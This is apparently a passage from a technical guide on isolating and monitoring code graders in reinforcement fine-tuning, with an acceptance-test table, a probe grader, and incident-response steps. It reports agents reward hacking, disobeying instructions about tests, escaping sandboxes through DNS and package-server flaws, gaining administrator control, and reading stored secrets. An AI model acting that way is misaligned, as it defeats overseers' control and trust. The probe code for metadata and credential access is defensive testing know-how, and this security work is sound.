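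Instructions can make a large difference. In preliminary tests, OpenAI's agents' tendency to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI used its production software and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a task). Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that worked in teams. Of the agents told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted.

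An RFT customer can tell the model in the prompt that the tests are off limits, but if the grader rewards cheating, the model will learn to disobey that instruction. Vaid's result is also a reason to give each rollout of an agent with tools its own workspace, so that agents can't copy each other's tricks.

InternetUA reports that in an August 2026 Anthropic study, models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. If the same happens in RFT, a customer who trains a model with a weak code grader could end up with one that misbehaves in work unrelated to code.

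## Testing the isolation and responding when it fails

One wrong setting can leave a well-designed sandbox open. In July 2026 the security company Irregular told OpenAI that this had happened in an evaluation Irregular ran with OpenAI's models. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them, and the fictional target of one exercise happened to share its name with a real domain. Trying a single outbound connection beforehand would have exposed the mistake.

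### An acceptance test

The checks below are for the provider's own team or an assessor with the provider's written permission. They do no damage, but a customer who runs them without permission may break the provider's terms. The expected results use OpenAI's published limits, and other providers would substitute their own.

| Check | Expected result | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Connect to the tester's own server by its numerical address | The connection fails and the server logs nothing | Hostile code can send out whatever it can read |
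| Look up a new random name under the tester's own domain | The lookup fails and the domain's name server receives no query | Code can leak keys and receive instructions through DNS |
| Connect to the metadata addresses | Both connections fail | Code can probably get the host's cloud credentials |
| Look for credentials in the environment and in standard files | There are none | Someone can copy them and try them from elsewhere, as happened at Langfuse |
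| Write a marker file, then look for it on the next call | The file is gone | One answer can affect the score of the next |
| Look for the same file from a second test account on the same host | The file is absent | Customers may be able to read or alter each other's data, so the service should not open |
| Run an endless loop, with a second process beside it | Both stop soon after two minutes | One grader can stall a job or wear down a host |
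| Fill 3 GB of memory | The grader stops near 2 GB and its neighbours keep running | One customer can crash another's graders |
| Return NaN, return text and raise an exception | Each call scores 0 and reports an error | An invalid score can reach the trainer and damage the weights |

For the memory check, the grader has to write to the memory it requests. Linux may not count memory against the limit until a program uses it, so a grader that only reserves 3 GB could fail to trigger the limit.

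The first five checks fit into one Python grader:

```python
import os, socket

WORDS = ("KEY", "SECRET", "TOKEN", "PASSWORD", "CREDENTIAL")
K8S_TOKEN = "/var/run/secrets/kubernetes.io/serviceaccount/token"

def connects(address, port):
    try:
        socket.create_connection((address, port), timeout=3).close()
        return True
    except OSError:
        return False

def resolves(name):
    try:
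        socket.getaddrinfo(name, 443)
        return True
    except OSError:
        return False

def grade(sample, item):
    marker = "/tmp/" + item["marker"]
    findings = [
        connects(item["test_server"], 443),
        resolves(item["test_name"]),
        connects("169.254.169.254", 80) or connects("169.254.170.23", 80),
        os.path.exists(K8S_TOKEN)
            or any(w in name.upper() for name in os.environ for w in WORDS),
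        os.path.exists(marker),
    ]
    open(marker, "w").close()
    return 1 - sum(2**i for i, found in enumerate(findings) if found) / 32
```

A sandbox that passes every check scores 1.0. Each finding subtracts a different amount, so 0.9375 means only the name lookup worked, and 0.625 means the grader reached a metadata address and found a possible credential. A full pass scores 1 because OpenAI gives a crashed grader 0, and a crash would otherwise look like a secure sandbox. A strict seccomp filter may kill the grader at its first connection attempt, which also gives 0, and the tester then has to run the checks one at a time.

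The tester should first run the same code on an ordinary computer, where the connection and the lookup ought to succeed. Otherwise, a typo in the server's address would look like a blocked network.

DNS lookups also need to be checked from outside the sandbox. If the provider blocks only the reply, the lookup fails inside the sandbox even though the query, with any data hidden in it, has already left. The tester therefore needs their own domain, with a name server whose log they can read. They also need to look up a new name under that domain in every call, because a cached reply could keep the query from reaching the server.

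The credential check reads the names of environment variables but not their values, so it can raise false alarms. For example, some official Python images define a harmless variable called `GPG_KEY`.

For the two-account check, the provider's team should put both accounts on the same host. An assessor who can't do that may miss a leak by chance. Suppose a marker file from the first account survives in one of 100 reused sandboxes and the service assigns calls at random. Ten calls from the second account would have less than a 10% chance of finding the file, and reaching a 95% chance would take about 300 calls.

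The tester should run the grader both through test calls and in a small training job, since the two may use different sandboxes. Customers see mostly averages from a training job, so one successful lookup among 501 answers would be hard to notice, lowering the average by only about 0.0001. The provider's team can read the individual scores in the broker's records. If every answer scores 1.0, the update under the textbook algorithm is zero, so the test does not change the model.

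### What a clean result leaves open

The checks in the table test only known escape routes. In July 2026, OpenAI's network controls would have passed the first check on the night an agent escaped through an unknown flaw in the package server.

Unknown flaws in the kernel or the virtualisation software are the largest gap in the testing. A harmless grader can't test for these, because finding a new flaw means developing a working attack.

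Repeating a test helps only with faults that occur at random. If 3,000 calls show no failure, the true failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, which would still allow about ten failures in a job with 10,000 calls. This bound doesn't apply to a flaw that an attacker can trigger at will.

One remedy is to have skilled attackers search for new ways around the isolation. OpenAI uses its strongest models for this, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) reports that these red-teaming agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. A provider that had only run a checklist might have considered the same environment safe. But a red team can also miss routes, especially if it isn't very capable, so finding none doesn't prove that the environment is safe.

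The other remedy is to assume that the sandbox has already failed. The provider's team logs in to a grader host with full administrator rights and repeats the checks from there, testing whether the host can reach checkpoint storage, what its cloud role permits, and whether the training network accepts a connection from it. This drill needs no exploit, and it shows what an unknown flaw would expose. If time is short, the provider should run it first, because it shows whether one escape would reach the weights.

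### The standard OpenAI set for its own training

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company now contains models during research. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account, lists three layers: a sandbox with narrow permissions, a virtual machine around it, and a network and cloud boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Frontier training has no live internet access. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break through the layers. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, it pages security staff and automatically stops the job.

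OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that stops jobs. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the steps:

1. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to stop.
2. The next time the job asks for model output, the inference engine checks whether the job still has permission.
3. The engine finds the job marked as stopped and refuses the request.

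The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache in the permission check. The inference engine rejects the requests, so the halt works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If Control Room fails, the engine rejects all requests from frontier research jobs until the system recovers.

An escape on 20 September shows why a fast halt matters. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) traces it to a gap in DNS filtering, which let an agent working on a search task send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran on for about two and a half hours. At one megabyte per second, a program could copy out 9 GB in that time, compared with 35 MB in 35 seconds. Even 35 MB can hold thousands of keys, so a fast halt protects large weights much better than credentials.

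These measures very probably don't cover customer fine-tuning. OpenAI presents them as protection for its own frontier research, and its October post distinguishes research settings from customer use of released models. Control Room connects research workloads, while 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's external model services have their own shutdown procedures and a separate, more centralised architecture. A customer's job on o4-mini, an older released model, fits neither description well.

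A provider also couldn't copy Control Room unchanged for graders, because cutting off model output stops an agent but wouldn't stop a hostile Python grader, which runs without a model. The equivalent for a grader runner is a switch that stops the broker from sending answers, kills the sandboxes and closes the host's network connections. The switch should also work when the broker is down.

### What an outsider can establish

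A customer or reviewer without access to the provider's systems has to rely on documents, and each kind answers a different question.

| Evidence | What to look for | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Published limits | Network access, time, memory, leftover files and the handling of timeouts | Whether the provider enforces them |
| Audit reports | Whether the scope names the fine-tuning service, which period the audit covers and which exceptions the auditor found | Flaws that the auditor didn't look for |
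| Bug bounty rules | Whether grader escapes and access to other customers' data are in scope, and what testing the rules allow | Whether anyone skilled has tried |
| Contract terms | The deadline for reporting a breach, who pays for retraining and whether the customer may commission an audit | Whether the isolation works |

The grader documentation mostly helps with the first row. OpenAI's lists its limits and how it treats invalid scores, but doesn't explain how the company tests the sandbox. Microsoft and Google say little about their sandboxes beyond the limits already described. For graders on Bedrock, the reviewer should look for AWS's assurances about Lambda as a whole. At all four companies, what an audit or bug bounty covers matters more than whether one exists, because a report on a company's general cloud services may leave out a preview feature such as Microsoft's endpoint grader.

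Broader safety documents are a poor substitute for testing the isolation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices match legal requirements in California and the EU, and covers dangers such as cyber offence and harmful manipulation. A reviewer can't infer from it whether one customer's grader could read another customer's data.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* suggests a more useful format. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI wants such documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". A customer with medical records could ask an RFT provider for a short safety case covering graders. It would claim that no grader can reach another customer's data, name the boundaries that support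 this claim, and include dated results from the acceptance test and the drill on a compromised host.

### Watching for a failure

Graders are easier to monitor than research agents because they do so little. A Python grader never needs the network, so even one denied connection is worth investigating. Most will be innocent, such as when a grader can't find NLTK's `punkt_tab` and tries to download it. Attempts to reach a metadata address or a range of internal addresses are much harder to explain. If the sandbox has no network card, these attempts fail inside it and the host has no record of them, so the provider has to log them in the guest or go without a record.

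Some crashes are more likely than others to indicate an attack. An ordinary bug raises a Python exception. A segmentation fault, in which the operating system stops a program for misusing memory, usually comes from compiled code such as RDKit's. A series of these faults on slightly different inputs may mean that someone is developing an exploit. A crash of the virtual machine monitor is more serious, and even one justifies preserving the sandbox and investigating.

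Unusual use of the test interface can also be a warning sign. Customers normally test a grader a few times and then start a job. Thousands of test calls from an account that never trains a model, or source code that changes with every call, suggest that the customer is exploring the sandbox. The provider can also leave a decoy credential on each grader host that gives no access and triggers an alarm if anyone tries to use it.

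Someone then has to act on the alarm. On 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a network port scan in its research environment. Responders traced the scan to an evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it. Eight days later, responders found that agents had administrator control of the package server.

In August OpenAI adopted a stricter rule for likely breaches of a critical boundary: if the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An RFT provider can act sooner, since pausing a customer's job for an hour does little harm. Monitoring graders should also take less computing than monitoring models, which OpenAI estimates adds about 20% to the computing used for the inference being monitored.

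### Responding in order

The order matters because some steps destroy the evidence or time that others need.

1. Stop the grader runner and pause the trainers at the same moment. If the provider scores failed calls as 0 and the trainers keep going, they will update the models with a batch of false zeros. The host should lose its network connections but stay switched on, because shutting it down erases its memory.

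2. Preserve the sandbox, including its memory and disk, along with the host's logs, the grader's source and the broker's records. In the reference design each sandbox disappears after one answer, so the alarm itself has to trigger the copy. The copy may contain customers' data and needs the same protection.

3. Revoke and replace every credential that the host could reach, whether or not the logs show that anyone used it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents could read 956 stored secrets, including sensor credentials for its security monitoring tool. Responders therefore shouldn't rely only on logs that the intruder could have changed. They also need to look for new accounts, since replacing old passwords doesn't remove an account that the intruder created.

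4. Identify the other tenants. The list should include every customer whose graders ran on the host since its last known clean state, which may be long before the alarm. Rebuilding hosts every day keeps that period to 24 hours. On the earlier host with ten customers, this would still mean about 600,000 answers.

5. Decide which checkpoints to trust. If an intruder could have changed scores, every later checkpoint of the affected jobs is suspect. The provider can regrade stored answers in a clean sandbox, provided the grader gives the same answer the same score each time. If the intruder changed 1% of the scores at random, 300 regraded answers have a 95% chance of including one. An intruder who changed only a few chosen scores could escape this check, so going back to the last clean checkpoint is safer. For ten steps of a job like OpenAI's example, that costs about two hours and $200.

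6. Notify the affected customers, and any outside company that the intruder attacked from the provider's machines. Customers need to know which jobs and data the intruder could reach, and which of their own keys to replace. If personal data from the EU is involved, they may have only 72 hours to inform their regulator.

The fifth step depends on having a clean checkpoint. OpenAI kept the three checkpoints with the highest validation scores, so an intruder who can falsify scores can influence which ones are kept. A provider should therefore also keep some checkpoints selected by date. It should also block use of the model that the suspect job produced, because a hostile grader may have trained stolen data into it.

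OpenAI's disclosure policy is a model for deciding what to publish. According to 日本時事新聞, the company investigates every failed safeguard even if no harm resulted, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety advisory group settles disagreements.

Before restarting, the provider should add the intruder's route to the acceptance test and search for similar routes. OpenAI took its compromised package server offline on 5 July, preserved the storage and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet through a different flaw in the same software.
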